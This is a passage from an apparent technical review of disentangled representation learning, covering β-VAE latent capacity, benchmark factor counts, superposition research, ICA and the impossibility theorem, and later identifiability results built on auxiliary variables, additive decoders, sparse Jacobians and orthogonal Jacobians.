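So the penalty sets a minimum importance for each factor without limiting how many factors there can be. With β = 4, a single factor that adds variance 10 to the pictures has s = 11, and the model keeps a latent for it. A thousand factors that each add variance 0.01, in perpendicular directions, also add 10 in total. But s is only 1.01 for each, so the model drops all of them, even if it has a thousand unused latents. With β = 1, it would in principle keep them all.

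This calculation overstates the difficulty of encoding factors that are rare but large when present. A non-linear encoder can leave the latent at its prior in most pictures and incur the KL penalty mainly in the few where the factor appears.

Higgins and colleagues similarly found in practice that raising β could make a model lose some factors, particularly those that change the pixels only slightly. They also warn that the code has to be entangled if β leaves it with too little capacity for all the factors. This claim seems too strong, because a code can also keep the important factors and omit the others.

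A code can have too little capacity even when it has more latents than factors. dSprites contains 737,280 combinations of factor values, and specifying one takes about 13.5 nats. Locatello and colleagues trained AnnealedVAE with ten latents for the five factors, using six target capacities from 5 to 100 nats. At the two lowest, 5 and 10 nats, the code could not transmit every factor in full.

### Few factors in absolute terms

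The assumption that the factors are few comes mainly from the benchmarks. The five standard benchmarks have between three and seven factors, and researchers usually train models with ten latents on them.

| Dataset | Pictures | Factors | n | Latents left over from 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | white shapes on black | shape, size, rotation, horizontal position, vertical position | 5 | 5 |
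| Shapes3D | an object in a simple room | floor colour, wall colour, object colour, size, shape, viewing angle | 6 | 4 |
| Cars3D | computer-drawn cars | which car, camera height, viewing direction | 3 | 7 |
| SmallNORB | photographs of toys | category, camera height, viewing direction, lighting | 4 | 6 |
| MPI3D | a robot arm holding an object | object colour, shape, size, camera height, background colour, two arm positions | 7 | 3 |

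These counts depend partly on labelling. In Cars3D, "which car" is a single factor with 183 values, although the cars differ in many ways. The usual count for SmallNORB ignores the differences between the ten toys in each category. *ARD-VAE* (2025) counts six factors in dSprites, while Higgins and colleagues count five. The difference is probably colour, which the dataset lists as a factor although it is always white.

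Keeping the number of factors low also keeps these datasets to a practical size. They contain every combination of their factor values, so each new factor multiplies the size by the number of values it can take. Adding one factor with ten values to dSprites would produce more than 7 million pictures. A dataset with 30 factors would need over a billion, even if each factor had only two values.

Locatello and colleagues acknowledge that all their datasets have few independent factors and that they never varied the size of the latent space. However, their versions of dSprites do vary the number of random quantities that determine each picture. Color-dSprites rescales the three colour channels at random, for a total of eight quantities. Scream-dSprites puts the shape on a random patch of Munch's painting *The Scream* and randomly shifts each colour channel. The patch's position adds two quantities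 and the colour shifts add three, for a total of ten.

With ten latents in both cases, the reconstructions of Color-dSprites were reasonable, but those of Scream-dSprites lost the shape information. This is only weak evidence that the number of factors caused the failure, because the painted background also covers most of the image, and errors there add far more to the reconstruction loss than errors in the shape.

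### What happens to spare latents

A VAE can avoid the KL penalty on an unneeded latent by leaving it at the prior, and the decoder learns to ignore it. Researchers call such latents collapsed or passive, and the others active or informative. Lang and colleagues tell them apart by the average KL divergence of each latent. In one run on MNIST with 15 latents, seven averaged about 8 nats each and the other eight about 0.003, so the exact threshold hardly matters.

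*Disentangled Latent Spaces for Reduced Order Models using Deterministic Autoencoders* (2025) compares models with two and ten latents for simulated fluid flow. In a β-VAE with ten latents, the two most active had effects much like those in the two-latent model. Changing the third most active made no significant difference to the output. Some latents in a ten-latent deterministic autoencoder also barely affected the output.

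Passive latents may still carry some information. *Entropy-Based Characterisation of the Polarised Regime in Latent Variable Models* (2026) reports small but consistent improvements when a simple classifier receives the passive latents as well as the active ones, after normalisation. The paper also describes mixed latents, which have some features of both kinds.

Nor do spare latents always stay unused, since the ordinary VAE and DIP-VAE-I can both spread factors over more latents than necessary.

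It is tempting to read n off the number of active latents. Lang and colleagues' results show why this is risky. They made two synthetic tables with 4 and 6 true factors, and also trained on MNIST and CelebA, where nobody knows the true number. These are the highest counts of informative latents across repeated runs, for four of their six methods:

| Method | Table with 4 factors | Table with 6 factors | MNIST | CelebA |
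|---|---|---|---|---|
| bfVAE | 4 | 6 | 7 | 14 |
| FactorVAE | 3 | 6 | 9 | 8 |
| β-VAE | 4 | 9 | 14 | 1 |
| Ordinary VAE | 4 | 6 | 10 | 10 |

Most of the counts are right on the synthetic tables, but on CelebA they range from 1 to 14 for the same photographs. The CelebA counts must therefore depend on the training objective and its settings at least as much as on the data.

### Choosing the width without knowing n

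Higgins and colleagues say that β-VAE has the advantage of requiring no prior knowledge of the number of factors. DC-IGN, an earlier, partly supervised method, did require it, and when Higgins and colleagues tested InfoGAN on dSprites for comparison, they gave it five continuous codes, one for each factor. But β-VAE still needs at least as many latent variables as factors (M ≥ K), so the user has to know an upper limit on the number of factors.

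The usual approach is therefore to choose a large m and let the KL penalty switch off the latents that aren't needed. Higgins and colleagues used 10 latents for dSprites and 32 for chairs, faces and CelebA. *Bayes-Factor-VAE* (2019) justifies this approach on the grounds that the exact number of factors is unknown, but a large enough upper bound may be known. The method divides the latents into relevant and nuisance ones, and learns the prior instead of fixing it.

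*ARD-VAE* describes a method that estimates the number of relevant latents during training. Starting with ten latents, it ended with close to the assumed six on both dSprites and Shapes3D. The competing methods started with exactly six, which the paper calls a significant advantage that most applications would not offer. The match on dSprites is hard to interpret because only five factors vary there and rotation may need two latents.

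Another approach is to look for the smallest number of latents that works. *Disentangling Variational Autoencoders* (2022) reports a sensitivity analysis on handwritten digits that looked for a small number that would still maximise the ELBO. Three latents corresponded to the thickness, tilt and width of the digits.

Making m too large has a drawback. Higgins and colleagues trained models with 10 to 200 latents on dSprites, and report that models with more latents need a higher β. Their plot may exaggerate the trend because it shows β multiplied by m and divided by the number of pixels, which would rise with m even if the best β stayed the same.

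Every model in that experiment had at least ten latents for five factors, so the experiment can't show what happens when m is too small. The comparison by Locatello and colleagues can't show this either. A user who finds every latent active has reason to try a larger m. But finding some collapsed latents doesn't prove that the code includes every factor, because the KL penalty also removes factors that individually matter too little.

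### The objection from research on superposition

Two papers by researchers at the AI company Anthropic describe, and perhaps criticise, this assumption in the disentanglement literature. Elhage and colleagues write that disentanglement "often assumes a small number of important latent variables to explain the data". They accept that such variables exist, such as the orientation of objects, but ask what would happen if many rare and individually unimportant features were very important collectively. Superposition would then be the natural way for a model to represent those features.

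In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) say that the disentanglement literature generally assumes no more features than dimensions, whereas their own work starts from the idea that there are more. They trained sparse autoencoders with up to 34 million learned directions on one layer of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 were active for any one token (a word or part of a word).

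The largest autoencoder has 34 million directions, far more than ten latents, but this number is not a count of the model's features. The researchers chose it themselves, and about 65% of the directions were inactive throughout a sample of 10 million tokens.

Templeton and colleagues' description of the literature is fair. The inequality appears in the β-VAE problem statement and in later definitions, and all the standard benchmarks satisfy it. The main exception is the original review by Bengio and colleagues. Giving each factor its own coordinate also requires the assumption.

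The "small number" in Elhage and colleagues' description is a convention that fits the benchmarks and the way some authors introduce the subject. No objective described so far would have to change if there were 300 factors and 400 latents, but we can't tell from benchmarks with three to seven factors whether training would still succeed at that size.

These methods assume that each factor is important more than they assume that the factors are few. A β above 1 raises how important a factor must be for a β-VAE to encode it in a latent. The model therefore tends to discard the features that Elhage and colleagues have in mind, which matter little individually but a great deal together with thousands of others. Adding latents doesn't solve this problem unless the user also lowers β, which weakens the pressure that Higgins and colleagues relied on for disentanglement.

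Elhage and colleagues also suggest that superposition may be a major reason disentanglement is difficult, though they had not investigated the latent spaces of generative models. A shortage of latents can't explain the difficulties on the standard benchmarks, where Locatello and colleagues' models had ten latents for at most six labelled factors and still failed to disentangle them reliably. The suggestion is more plausible for natural photographs, where there could well be more factors than latents.

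In a footnote, Elhage and colleagues add that the usual Gaussian prior might even encourage superposition. A sparse factor is far from Gaussian because it is zero most of the time, but the sum of sparse factors gets closer to Gaussian as more are added. A latent that mixes many factors could therefore match the prior better than a latent that carries only one.

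## Can the factors' axes be found from data alone?

A model with enough latents for every factor can still learn the wrong axes, because unlabelled pictures don't show which axes are the true ones. Statisticians studied this problem as independent component analysis (ICA) before VAEs existed. ICA tries to recover independent signals, called sources, from measurements that mix them. The usual example is two people talking in a room with two microphones that each pick up both voices.

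### Linear mixing

In linear ICA, the measurements are **x** = A**z**, where the sources **z** are the factors and A is an unknown invertible matrix. For two voices and two microphones, A contains four numbers, which give how loudly each voice reaches each microphone. Doubling a voice's volume and halving its two numbers in A gives the same recordings, so the scale of a source is arbitrary and we can set its variance to 1.

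Correlations between the measurements almost determine A. The covariance matrix of **x** is AAᵀ, which contains three different numbers (two variances and a covariance), one fewer than A has. The missing number is an angle, because AR gives the same covariance as A for any rotation R (RRᵀ is the identity matrix). Whitening, which transforms the measurements so that they are uncorrelated and have variance 1, therefore gives the original sources turned by an unknown angle and perhaps mirrored. With n sources there are n(n − 1)/2 unknown angles, or 45 for ten sources.

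If both sources are Gaussian, no amount of data reveals the angle. Their joint density is

p(z₁, z₂) = (1/2π) exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2)

The probability density depends only on the distance from the origin, so the cloud of data points is round, and rotating it doesn't change its distribution. The rotated coordinates are also independent.

Other distributions leave traces of their axes. The ball's x and y, for example, fill a square, and a square turned by 45 degrees is a diamond. One way to find the angle uses excess kurtosis, which for a variable u with mean 0 and variance 1 is E[u⁴] − 3. It is zero for a Gaussian, negative for a flat distribution and positive for one with a sharp peak and long tails. If the sources have excess kurtosis κ₁ and κ₂, the mixture cos θ · z₁ + sin θ · z₂ has

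κ = κ₁ cos⁴θ + κ₂ sin⁴θ

A uniform source has an excess kurtosis κ of −1.2. Mixing two uniform sources gives κ = −1.05 at 15 degrees, −0.75 at 30 degrees and −0.6 at 45 degrees, so the true axes are where κ is furthest from zero. For two Gaussian sources, κ is zero at every angle, so it cannot be used to find the axes.

Linear ICA recovers the sources, up to order, scale and sign, if at most one of them is Gaussian. Pierre Comon published this result in 1994, and Locatello and colleagues call it a milestone for factor analysis. If only z₂ is Gaussian, κ is κ₁ cos⁴θ, which is furthest from zero along the axis of z₁, and the axis of z₂ must be perpendicular to it. If two or more sources are Gaussian, linear ICA can't separate them from one another.

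Sparse sources are especially easy to separate because they are far from Gaussian. The lamp that is on in 1 picture out of 100 has an excess kurtosis of about 95. ICA can also separate factors that matter equally, which a VAE's diagonal covariance can't do. Given many examples of the code (x + y, x − y), ICA would recover x and y.

The standard method needs at least as many measurements as sources, and separating more sources than measurements takes further assumptions. It also needs the mixing to be linear, but pictures aren't linear in their factors. For example, when a ball in a picture moves twice as far, the change in each pixel doesn't double.

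### Non-linear mixing

Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen showed in 1999 that independence is no longer enough to identify the factors when the mixing can be any smooth invertible function, because independent coordinates become too easy to construct. Given any two continuous measurements, we can replace the first with its rank (the fraction of cases with a lower value) and the second with its rank among only the cases that share the same first value. The two new coordinates are always uniform and independent.

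Applied to x + y and x − y in the ball example, this recipe gives a simple formula. In the half of the picture where x + y is at most 1, the new code is

((x + y)²/2, x/(x + y))

In the other half, the code is (1 − (2 − x − y)²/2, (1 − y)/(2 − x − y)). A ball at (0.2, 0.4) has the code (0.18, 0.33), and moving it sideways to (0.3, 0.4) changes the code to about (0.25, 0.43). Each coordinate of the code depends on both x and y, but over the whole dataset the two coordinates are independent and uniform, just as x and y are.

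This curved code therefore has zero total correlation. FactorVAE and β-TCVAE penalise the rotated code (x + y, x − y) because its latents are dependent, but their penalty is the same for the curved code as for (x, y).

### The impossibility theorem

Locatello and colleagues extended the argument to disentanglement in 2019. They proved that for any two or more independent factors **z** whose joint distribution has a density, infinitely many invertible functions f mix the factors completely. Every coordinate of f(**z**) depends on every factor almost everywhere, yet f(**z**) has the same distribution as **z**.

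The proof gets around the fact that most distributions are not round by making them round first:

1. Convert each factor to its rank, which makes it uniform.
2. Convert each rank to the value with that rank in a standard normal distribution. The factors are now independent Gaussians.
3. Rotate the result with a matrix that has no zero entries. This mixes all the factors but leaves the Gaussian distribution unchanged.
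4. Undo the second step and then the first, which restores the original distribution.

If the third step uses a 45-degree rotation, the ball's position (0.5, 0.9) becomes (0.18, 0.82). Moving the ball sideways to (0.6, 0.9) gives (0.23, 0.86), so both new coordinates change. Infinitely many rotations are suitable, and each gives a different f.

The same data can be described by two accounts. In one, the factors are **z** and the generator is g. In the other, the factors are f(**z**), and the generator first applies the inverse of f and then g. Both accounts produce the same pictures with the same probabilities, so we can't tell from the pictures which is true. Yet a code that is axis-aligned for one is thoroughly mixed for the other. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, add that even unlimited data would not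 help.

The theorem is about mixed axes, and it holds no matter how many latents the code has. Both accounts have the same number of factors, so the difficulty doesn't come from having too few latents.

But the theorem treats all generators as equally plausible, and they usually aren't. In the ball example, raising one true factor moves the ball in a straight line at constant speed, while raising one coordinate of f(**z**) moves it along a curve at a changing speed. A training method that favoured simple generators might well choose the true factors over f(**z**). In their commentary, Locatello and colleagues say that the theorem doesn't account for the structure of real generators, and that a preference built into the model may be enough in practice.

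Such a preference, or inductive bias, must lead the model to one particular solution, and that solution must be the true one for the data. The diagonal covariance of a VAE can lead the model to a single wrong solution if the true factors don't change the picture in perpendicular directions.

### How well the existing methods choose

Locatello and colleagues also tested how well the inductive biases of existing methods suit the standard datasets. They trained β-VAE, AnnealedVAE, FactorVAE, β-TCVAE, DIP-VAE-I and DIP-VAE-II on seven datasets, using six regularisation strengths (the values of β, γ and so on) for each method and 50 random seeds for every combination, for a total of 12,600 models. All the models had the same network architecture and optimiser, so any difference between methods should come from the objective. The researchers then scored the models on six measures of disentanglement,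 all of which use the true factors.

Stronger regularisation generally lowered the total correlation of the sampled codes, the form of the latents that the objectives penalise. But researchers usually use the encoder's means, without the noise, as the representation. The total correlation of the means generally rose, except with DIP-VAE-I, which directly penalises correlations between them. These estimates came from fitted Gaussians, so they capture only linear dependence.

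No method was consistently the best. On average across cases, the objective explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. The objective and the regularisation strength together explained 59%, and the remaining 41% came from the random seed. Locatello and colleagues conclude that the objective matters less than strength and seed. Strength and seed together did explain more of the variance than the objective, but strength added only 22 percentage points, fewer than the objective's 37.

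The random seed affected results so much that a good run with poor settings often beat a bad run with good settings. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use these methods, because a user without labels needs another way to tell whether a run went well. Locatello and colleagues tried the reconstruction error, the KL term, the ELBO and the total correlation, but none reliably tracked disentanglement.

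They also tried choosing the settings on a dataset with known factors and transferring them to another dataset. In each of 10,000 trials, they picked the method and strength that scored best in one case and compared the transferred result with a randomly chosen model. The table gives the share of trials in which the transferred settings did at least as well as the random choice.

| | Random other dataset | Same dataset, new seed |
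|---|---|---|
| Random other measure | 54.9% | 62.6% |
| Same measure | 59.3% | 80.7% |

Ties count as successes, so a strategy with no merit would score slightly above 50%. The 54.9% is therefore close to chance. Settings do matter, as the 80.7% shows, but getting that benefit requires labels for that particular dataset.

Locatello and colleagues used the same models to find that disentanglement didn't reduce the need for labelled examples. For each model, they trained a classifier to predict the true factors from the code, and divided its accuracy after 100 examples by its accuracy after 10,000. More disentangled codes did not reliably have a higher ratio. Locatello and colleagues warn that this result might change with models that disentangle reliably, since the ones they tested did not.

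*A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* extends the study to more than 14,000 models and eight datasets and reaches the same main conclusions. The theorem is about arbitrary data, so it can't predict how often β-VAE succeeds on dSprites, and these experiments don't test it. They show that the methods' inductive biases are too weak, or too poorly matched to the data, to be relied on. One likely reason is that several factors in these datasets, such as horizontal and vertical position, matter about equally, so the choice of axes depends partly on the random seed.

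### Adding information about the factors

*Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation* (Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues, 2023) describes two general ways around the problem. One adds structure to the distribution of the factors, and the other restricts the generator. Methods of the first kind usually need some data besides single unlabelled pictures.

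An auxiliary variable, u, is something we observe along with each picture, such as the time of day or place it was taken. It can help us find the factors' axes if it changes how the factors are distributed. Suppose two Gaussian factors both have variance 1 in the morning, but the first has variance 4 in the afternoon. The afternoon data then form an ellipse whose long axis lies along the first factor, whereas the morning data are round and can't be used to find the axes.

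Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2020) extended this idea to non-linear generators in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, which introduced a method called iVAE. They assume that the factors are independent once u is known. The log-density of a picture is then a sum of one term per factor, minus a term for how much the generator stretches space at that point. The stretching doesn't depend on u, so it cancels when we compare two values of u:

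log p(**x**|u) − log p(**x**|u₀) = Σᵢ [log p(zᵢ|u) − log p(zᵢ|u₀)]

The right-hand side no longer contains the unknown generator, so any other model that fits the data must give the same differences with its own latents.

If the factors are Gaussian with mean 0 and u changes their variances, the right-hand side is a weighted sum of the squares zᵢ², plus a constant. With enough values of u, we can solve for each zᵢ² as a linear mixture of the squared latents. Further conditions on smoothness reduce the mixture to a permutation. But if u shifts only the means and leaves the variances at 1, the differences are linear in the factors. We can then recover only a linear mixture of the factors, even with more data, because rotated factors would fit the assumptions equally well.

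In the variance example, we need at least n + 1 values of u because each factor adds an unknown weight, so 300 factors need at least 301 values. The theory has no upper limit on n, but the data must include more values of u as n grows.

Pairs of pictures can replace the auxiliary variable. In *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020) study pairs that share some factors, without labels for which ones are shared. Suppose two pictures show the ball at the same height but at different horizontal positions. Then y stays the same in the code (x, y), but both numbers change in the rotated code. If other pairs share x instead of y, and we require some latent to stay the same in every pair, only codes that separate x from y remain.

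One training method compares the encoder's outputs for two pictures that share some factors, treats the latents that differ least as shared, and averages their values across the pair. The set of shared factors has to vary from pair to pair. If size and colour always changed together, the pairs would provide no way to separate them.

Video naturally provides such pairs, because most things change little from one frame to the next. SlowVAE, a method by Klindt, Schott and colleagues (2020), assumes that the change in each factor between frames follows a distribution with a sharp peak at zero and long tails, such as the Laplace distribution. Under a Laplace distribution, the negative log-probability of a change is proportional to its absolute size, apart from a constant. A step of length 1 along one factor therefore adds 1 unit. If we turn the axes by 45 degrees, the same step becomes two changes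 of about 0.71 each, which together add 1.41 units. The changes in the video are therefore most probable when described along the true axes.

If the changes were Gaussian, the penalty would depend on their squares, and 0.71² + 0.71² is 1 again, so the penalty would not favour any axes. The same obstacle arises in linear ICA.

SlowVAE finds the axes along which change is sparse, which may differ from the ones a person would choose. If the ball usually rolled along one diagonal or the other, the method would favour x + y and x − y.

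### Restricting the generator

The other approach works with single pictures but requires assumptions about how the factors produce them. Lachapelle and colleagues assume that the picture is a sum of parts, each depending on its own block of factors. A picture of two balls, for instance, is the sum of a picture of each ball, and each ball's horizontal and vertical positions form one block.

To see how this fixes the blocks, suppose a picture is a(z₁) + b(z₂) and a model learns the mixed latents h₁ and h₂, with z₁ = h₁ + h₂ and z₂ = h₁ − h₂. The learned decoder must also be a sum of separate parts, so changing h₂ can't alter the effect of h₁, which means the second derivative of the picture with respect to h₁ and h₂ must be zero. But this derivative is a″(z₁) − b″(z₂), which is zero only if the two parts curve in exactly the same way at every pixel, and in ordinary pictures of two separate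 balls they don't.

If both parts are linear, a″ and b″ are zero everywhere and the argument fails. Lachapelle and colleagues therefore require the generator to be sufficiently non-linear. Their exact condition also requires at least 2n pixel values when each block contains one of the n factors. A colour picture of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 values, so it would allow thousands of factors.

The result recovers the blocks but not the axes inside them. We would know which latents describe the first ball, but those latents could be any invertible transformation of its x and y coordinates. However, the factors don't have to be independent. The main theorem mostly requires that the learned decoder rebuild the training pictures exactly and that the set of factor values be connected.

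Lachapelle and colleagues tested this on pictures of two coloured balls. They scored each model from 0 to 100 by how well its learned blocks predicted the true ones, and averaged the scores over ten runs.

| What varied | Additive decoder | Ordinary decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Heights only | 91.5 | 70.6 |
| Both coordinates, independent | 92.2 | 53.9 |
| Both coordinates, dependent | 99.9 | 78.1 |

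Both decoders rebuilt the pictures well, so reconstruction quality would not have revealed the difference. In the test where only the balls' heights varied, no training picture showed both balls in the upper half, but the additive decoder could still draw that scene by combining the parts it had learned. The main limitation is occlusion. When one ball hides part of another, the picture is no longer a sum, and Lachapelle and colleagues removed such pictures from the tests where both coordinates varied.

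### Sparse effects

Other results restrict which pixels a factor can affect. The restriction is on the generator's Jacobian, a table with a row for each pixel and a column for each factor. Each entry is the rate at which that pixel changes when that factor changes. A Jacobian is sparse if many of its entries are zero.

Suppose two factors affect 100 pixels each and share 20 of them. The Jacobian then has 200 non-zero entries. If we replace one factor with a mixture of the two, its column has up to 180 non-zero entries. Even if the effects cancelled exactly at all 20 shared pixels, the column would have 160 and the whole Jacobian 260, so the true axes give the sparsest Jacobian.

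With 60 shared pixels, the same chance cancellation would leave 80 pixels in the mixed column and 180 in total, so the wrong axes could be sparser. In general, the true axes are sure to be the sparsest if the factors share less than half of their pixels.

Matthes, Han and Shen (2025), in *Mechanistic Independence*, a paper later published at the ICLR 2026 conference, bring several such conditions into one framework. They define factors by how they act on the observation and make almost no assumptions about how the factors are distributed. Their main conditions are:

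- **Disjoint effects:** no pixel responds to more than one factor.
- **Overlap without inclusion:** factors may share pixels, but the pixels that one affects never include all the pixels that another affects.
- **A sparsity gap:** every set of axes that mixes the factors has a denser Jacobian than the true axes.
- **No interaction:** certain higher derivatives that involve two factors are zero. The simplest version is the additive decoder.

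Each condition leads to a theorem of the same form. If the true factors meet the condition and can't be split further, a learned representation that also meets it recovers the factors, up to their order and an invertible change within each one. Some theorems have additional requirements. For example, in the theorem for overlap without inclusion, the learned Jacobian must have no more non-zero entries than the true one.

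A "factor" here can have several dimensions, so these theorems recover subspaces. With the single ball, moving it sideways, up or along a diagonal changes nearly every pixel of the blob. No choice of axes makes the Jacobian noticeably sparser, so we should expect x and y to come out as a single two-dimensional factor. Sparsity could separate the ball from another object but would not find the horizontal and vertical axes.

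Matthes and colleagues acknowledge that shadows, reflections, transparency and partial occlusion in real images all break the requirement of disjoint effects. The condition that allows overlap without inclusion permits most of these, but it fails if, for example, an object is visible only as a reflection in another.

The sparsity gap is less strict, but optimising it directly is impractical. Matthes and colleagues tried a simpler penalty that multiplies the effects of each pair of blocks on each pixel and sums the products. On synthetic data with two to five blocks, it worked when the overlap was small. With more overlap, training settled on poor solutions more often.

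Sparsity can also be combined with independence to separate individual factors. *Towards Identifiable Representations Under Misspecified Structure* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) does this for data whose noise depends on the factors.

### Perpendicular effects

Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (June 2026) proved in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* that two conditions on the factors are enough to recover individual coordinates. The first is that at every point, different factors change the picture in perpendicular directions, so the columns of the Jacobian are orthogonal. The second is that all combinations of factor values are possible, though the factors don't have to be independent and some combinations may be much more common than others.

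Only (x, y) meets both conditions. The two false codes from earlier in this section each fail one. For a round ball, the rotated code (x + y, x − y) meets the first condition, because movements along the two diagonals also change the picture in perpendicular directions. But it fails the second, since x + y can be 2 only when x − y is 0. The curved code ((x + y)²/2, x/(x + y)) allows all combinations, but its two coordinates don't change the picture in perpendicular directions.

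Simon and colleagues give a similar example with polar coordinates, which describe the ball by its distance and angle from a fixed point. On a rectangular field, the greatest possible distance depends on the angle, so some combinations of distance and angle never occur. The choice of axes depends on the shape of the field. On a circular field, x and y would also fail the test, because a ball at the far right can't also be at the top.

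The proof compares the learned code with the true factors. After rescaling, both fill a box, so the map from one to the other must send corners to corners and edges to edges. Only one factor varies along an edge, so only one latent can vary there. This fixes the axes at the edges of the box. Simon and colleagues need a further technical condition to extend the result to the inside. Roughly, if the factors' directions turn when several factors vary together, that turning must be predictable from varying the factors one at a time.

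Perpendicular effects alone are not enough to find the factors' axes. Matthes and colleagues point out that, without assumptions about the distribution of the factors, even the most restrictive version leaves an unknown linear mixture and shift. Simon and colleagues can remove this ambiguity by assuming either that all combinations of factor values occur, or that the factors are independent and at most one is Gaussian, as in linear ICA.

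To test the theory, they trained 720 normalising flows, which are invertible networks that turn data into codes with a chosen distribution, on synthetic data with 3, 6 or 9 factors. Ordinary flows fitted the data well but failed to recover the factors. Flows with a penalty for non-perpendicular effects often came close to perfect recovery, and did about as well with dependent factors as with independent ones. The ordinary flows' failure also illustrates the impossibility theorem in practice, since their training loss already includes a total correlation term.

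A second experiment removed the preference for perpendicular effects from a β-VAE by letting the encoder output much more flexible distributions than a Gaussian with diagonal covariance. Average scores fell on all five measures. On one, DCI, they fell from 0.19 to 0.10 on dSprites and from 0.53 to 0.18 on Shapes3D. A more flexible encoder may also change training in other ways, but the result agrees with what Rolínek and colleagues found when they allowed tilted Gaussians.

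Simon and colleagues give a precise restriction under which the axes can be found. They say their work challenges the claim that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible, but it doesn't contradict the theorem, which rules out success only for arbitrary generators.

How useful this is depends on whether real factors obey the restriction. Simon and colleagues treat perpendicular effects as part of the definition of a separate factor, so they don't think the restriction needs checking in each dataset. But the method may not find the particular factors someone has in mind, such as age and hair colour. Enforcing the restriction on large models is also an open problem.

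### How many latents the theorems allow

All these results concern codes whose axes mix the factors. They don't cover codes with too few dimensions, because the theorems assume a model that reproduces the data exactly, with an invertible relation between factors and codes. When the factors vary freely and continuously, this assumption implies at least as many latents as factors.

The theorems also assume there are no spare latents. Their proofs require the map from the learned code to the true factors to be invertible between spaces of equal dimension. With three latents for the ball's two factors, a model could learn (x, y, x + y). The third latent mixes both factors, but exact reconstruction alone can't rule out this code because the code loses no information.

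So even the standard experiments, which have latents to spare, fall outside the theory.

In the table, "coordinates" means each factor separately, up to order and rescaling, and "subspaces" means blocks of factors that may stay mixed inside.

| Result | Main assumptions | What it recovers | Factors (n) and latents (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear ICA | linear mixing; independent factors, at most one Gaussian | coordinates | n = m; extra measurements are allowed |
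| Auxiliary variable (iVAE) | factors independent given u, which changes their distributions in enough ways | a linear mixture of functions of the factors, or coordinates under further conditions | n = m |
| Pairs with shared factors | the set of shared factors varies enough between pairs | coordinates, or subspaces if some factors always change together | n = m |
| Sparse change over time (SlowVAE) | most factors change little between frames, with occasional large changes | coordinates | n = m |
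| Additive decoders (Lachapelle and colleagues) | the picture is a sum of sufficiently non-linear parts | subspaces | n = m |
| Sparse effects and other forms of mechanistic independence (Matthes and colleagues) | factors act on the picture in sufficiently separate ways | subspaces | n = m in total, though one learned block may hold several factors |
| Orthogonal Jacobians (Simon and colleagues) | perpendicular effects; all combinations of factors possible | coordinates | n = m |

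## Does a disentangled representation have to be aligned with the axes?

Some of the theorems just described recover only blocks of factors and leave the axes inside each block undetermined. Whether such a result counts as disentanglement depends on the definition, and one formal definition doesn't require alignment with the axes.

### A definition based on transformations

*Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (Higgins, Amos and colleagues, 2018) starts from the ways the world can change. Its example is a small grid containing one object, which can move horizontally, move vertically or step around a circle of hues. If the object leaves the grid at one edge, it reappears at the opposite edge. These changes form a group, which means we can carry out any two in a row and undo any of them. The group splits into three subgroups (horizontal moves, vertical moves and colour changes),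 each of which changes only one property.

A code is disentangled with respect to this split if it meets three conditions:

1. Every transformation of the world has a matching transformation of the code.
2. Transforming the world and then encoding it gives the same result as encoding it and then transforming the code. In symbols, f(g·w) = g·f(w), where w is the state of the world, g is a transformation and f produces the code.
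3. The space of codes divides into independent subspaces, one for each subgroup, and each subgroup changes only its own subspace.

A subspace is a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent that passes through the origin. A stricter version, the linear disentangled representation, also requires each transformation to act on the code by matrix multiplication.

A subspace may need more than one dimension. Hue and the rotation angle in dSprites both wrap around, so each needs two. If hue is an angle θ, a linear code for it is (cos θ, sin θ). Shifting the hue by an angle φ rotates this pair by φ. For example, a hue of 30° has the code (0.87, 0.50), and a shift of 90° changes the code to (−0.50, 0.87).

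There is also no preferred axis within the plane. The two coordinates depend on which hue we call 0°, and starting from yellow instead of red would rotate the circle without making the code any better or worse. The plane can't be split further, because any rotation other than a half turn or a full turn moves every line through the origin.

In the grid world, the two positions also wrap around, so the linear code that Higgins and colleagues construct uses a pair of numbers for each of the three factors, six dimensions in total. When they trained AnnealedVAE on pictures of such a world, it learned a simpler code with roughly one straight axis per factor. That code approximately met the general definition, but it lost the wrap-around and was not strictly linear.

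Many codes that are not axis-aligned satisfy the general definition. In the ball's rotated code (x + y, x − y), for example, changing x moves the code along one line and changing y moves it along another, so each factor has its own subspace. Even (x + y, y) qualifies, because the subspaces must be independent but need not be perpendicular.

Some apparent factors can't be separated under this definition. For example, the code needs a single subspace for the rotations of a solid object about all three axes, because the result depends on the order of the rotations. Turning an object by 90° about one axis and then another gives a different result from turning it in the opposite order.

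The definition doesn't say how to split the group of changes into subgroups. If we treat every change as part of one big subgroup, any code that loses no information is trivially disentangled. Some groups can also be split in ways that mix colour with position. Higgins and colleagues suggest that an agent could discover the natural split by acting on the world and seeing what stays the same. *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments* (2019) makes the stronger claim that interaction is necessary. Under either view, the learner would need more than the single unlabelled pictures covered by the impossibility theorem.

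### Free axes still need enough dimensions

The dimensions of independent subspaces add up to at most m, the width of the representation. Each factor needs at least one dimension, so the number of factors, n, can't exceed m. The definition therefore no longer requires factors to lie along the axes, but it still limits how many there can be. Circular factors like hue lower the limit further because each needs two dimensions in a linear code.

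The lamp code (x + 2s, y + 2s) fails the definition for this reason. It could meet only the looser version that Higgins and colleagues give for codes that aren't treated as vector spaces. The parts in that version are just sets of values, so the lamp code's threshold rule is enough. For ordinary vector codes, allowing any choice of axes does not by itself allow superposition.

### Networks that learn linear but unaligned codes

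Networks can learn codes of this kind without any pressure to align them with the axes. In *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning*, Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024) trained networks on factors drawn uniformly between −0.5 and 0.5, with two factors in the main experiments. At each of 20 time steps, the network received a noisy copy of the factors, scrambled by a fixed random network. It then had to answer several yes-or-no questions at once, each about which side of a line the true point lay on.

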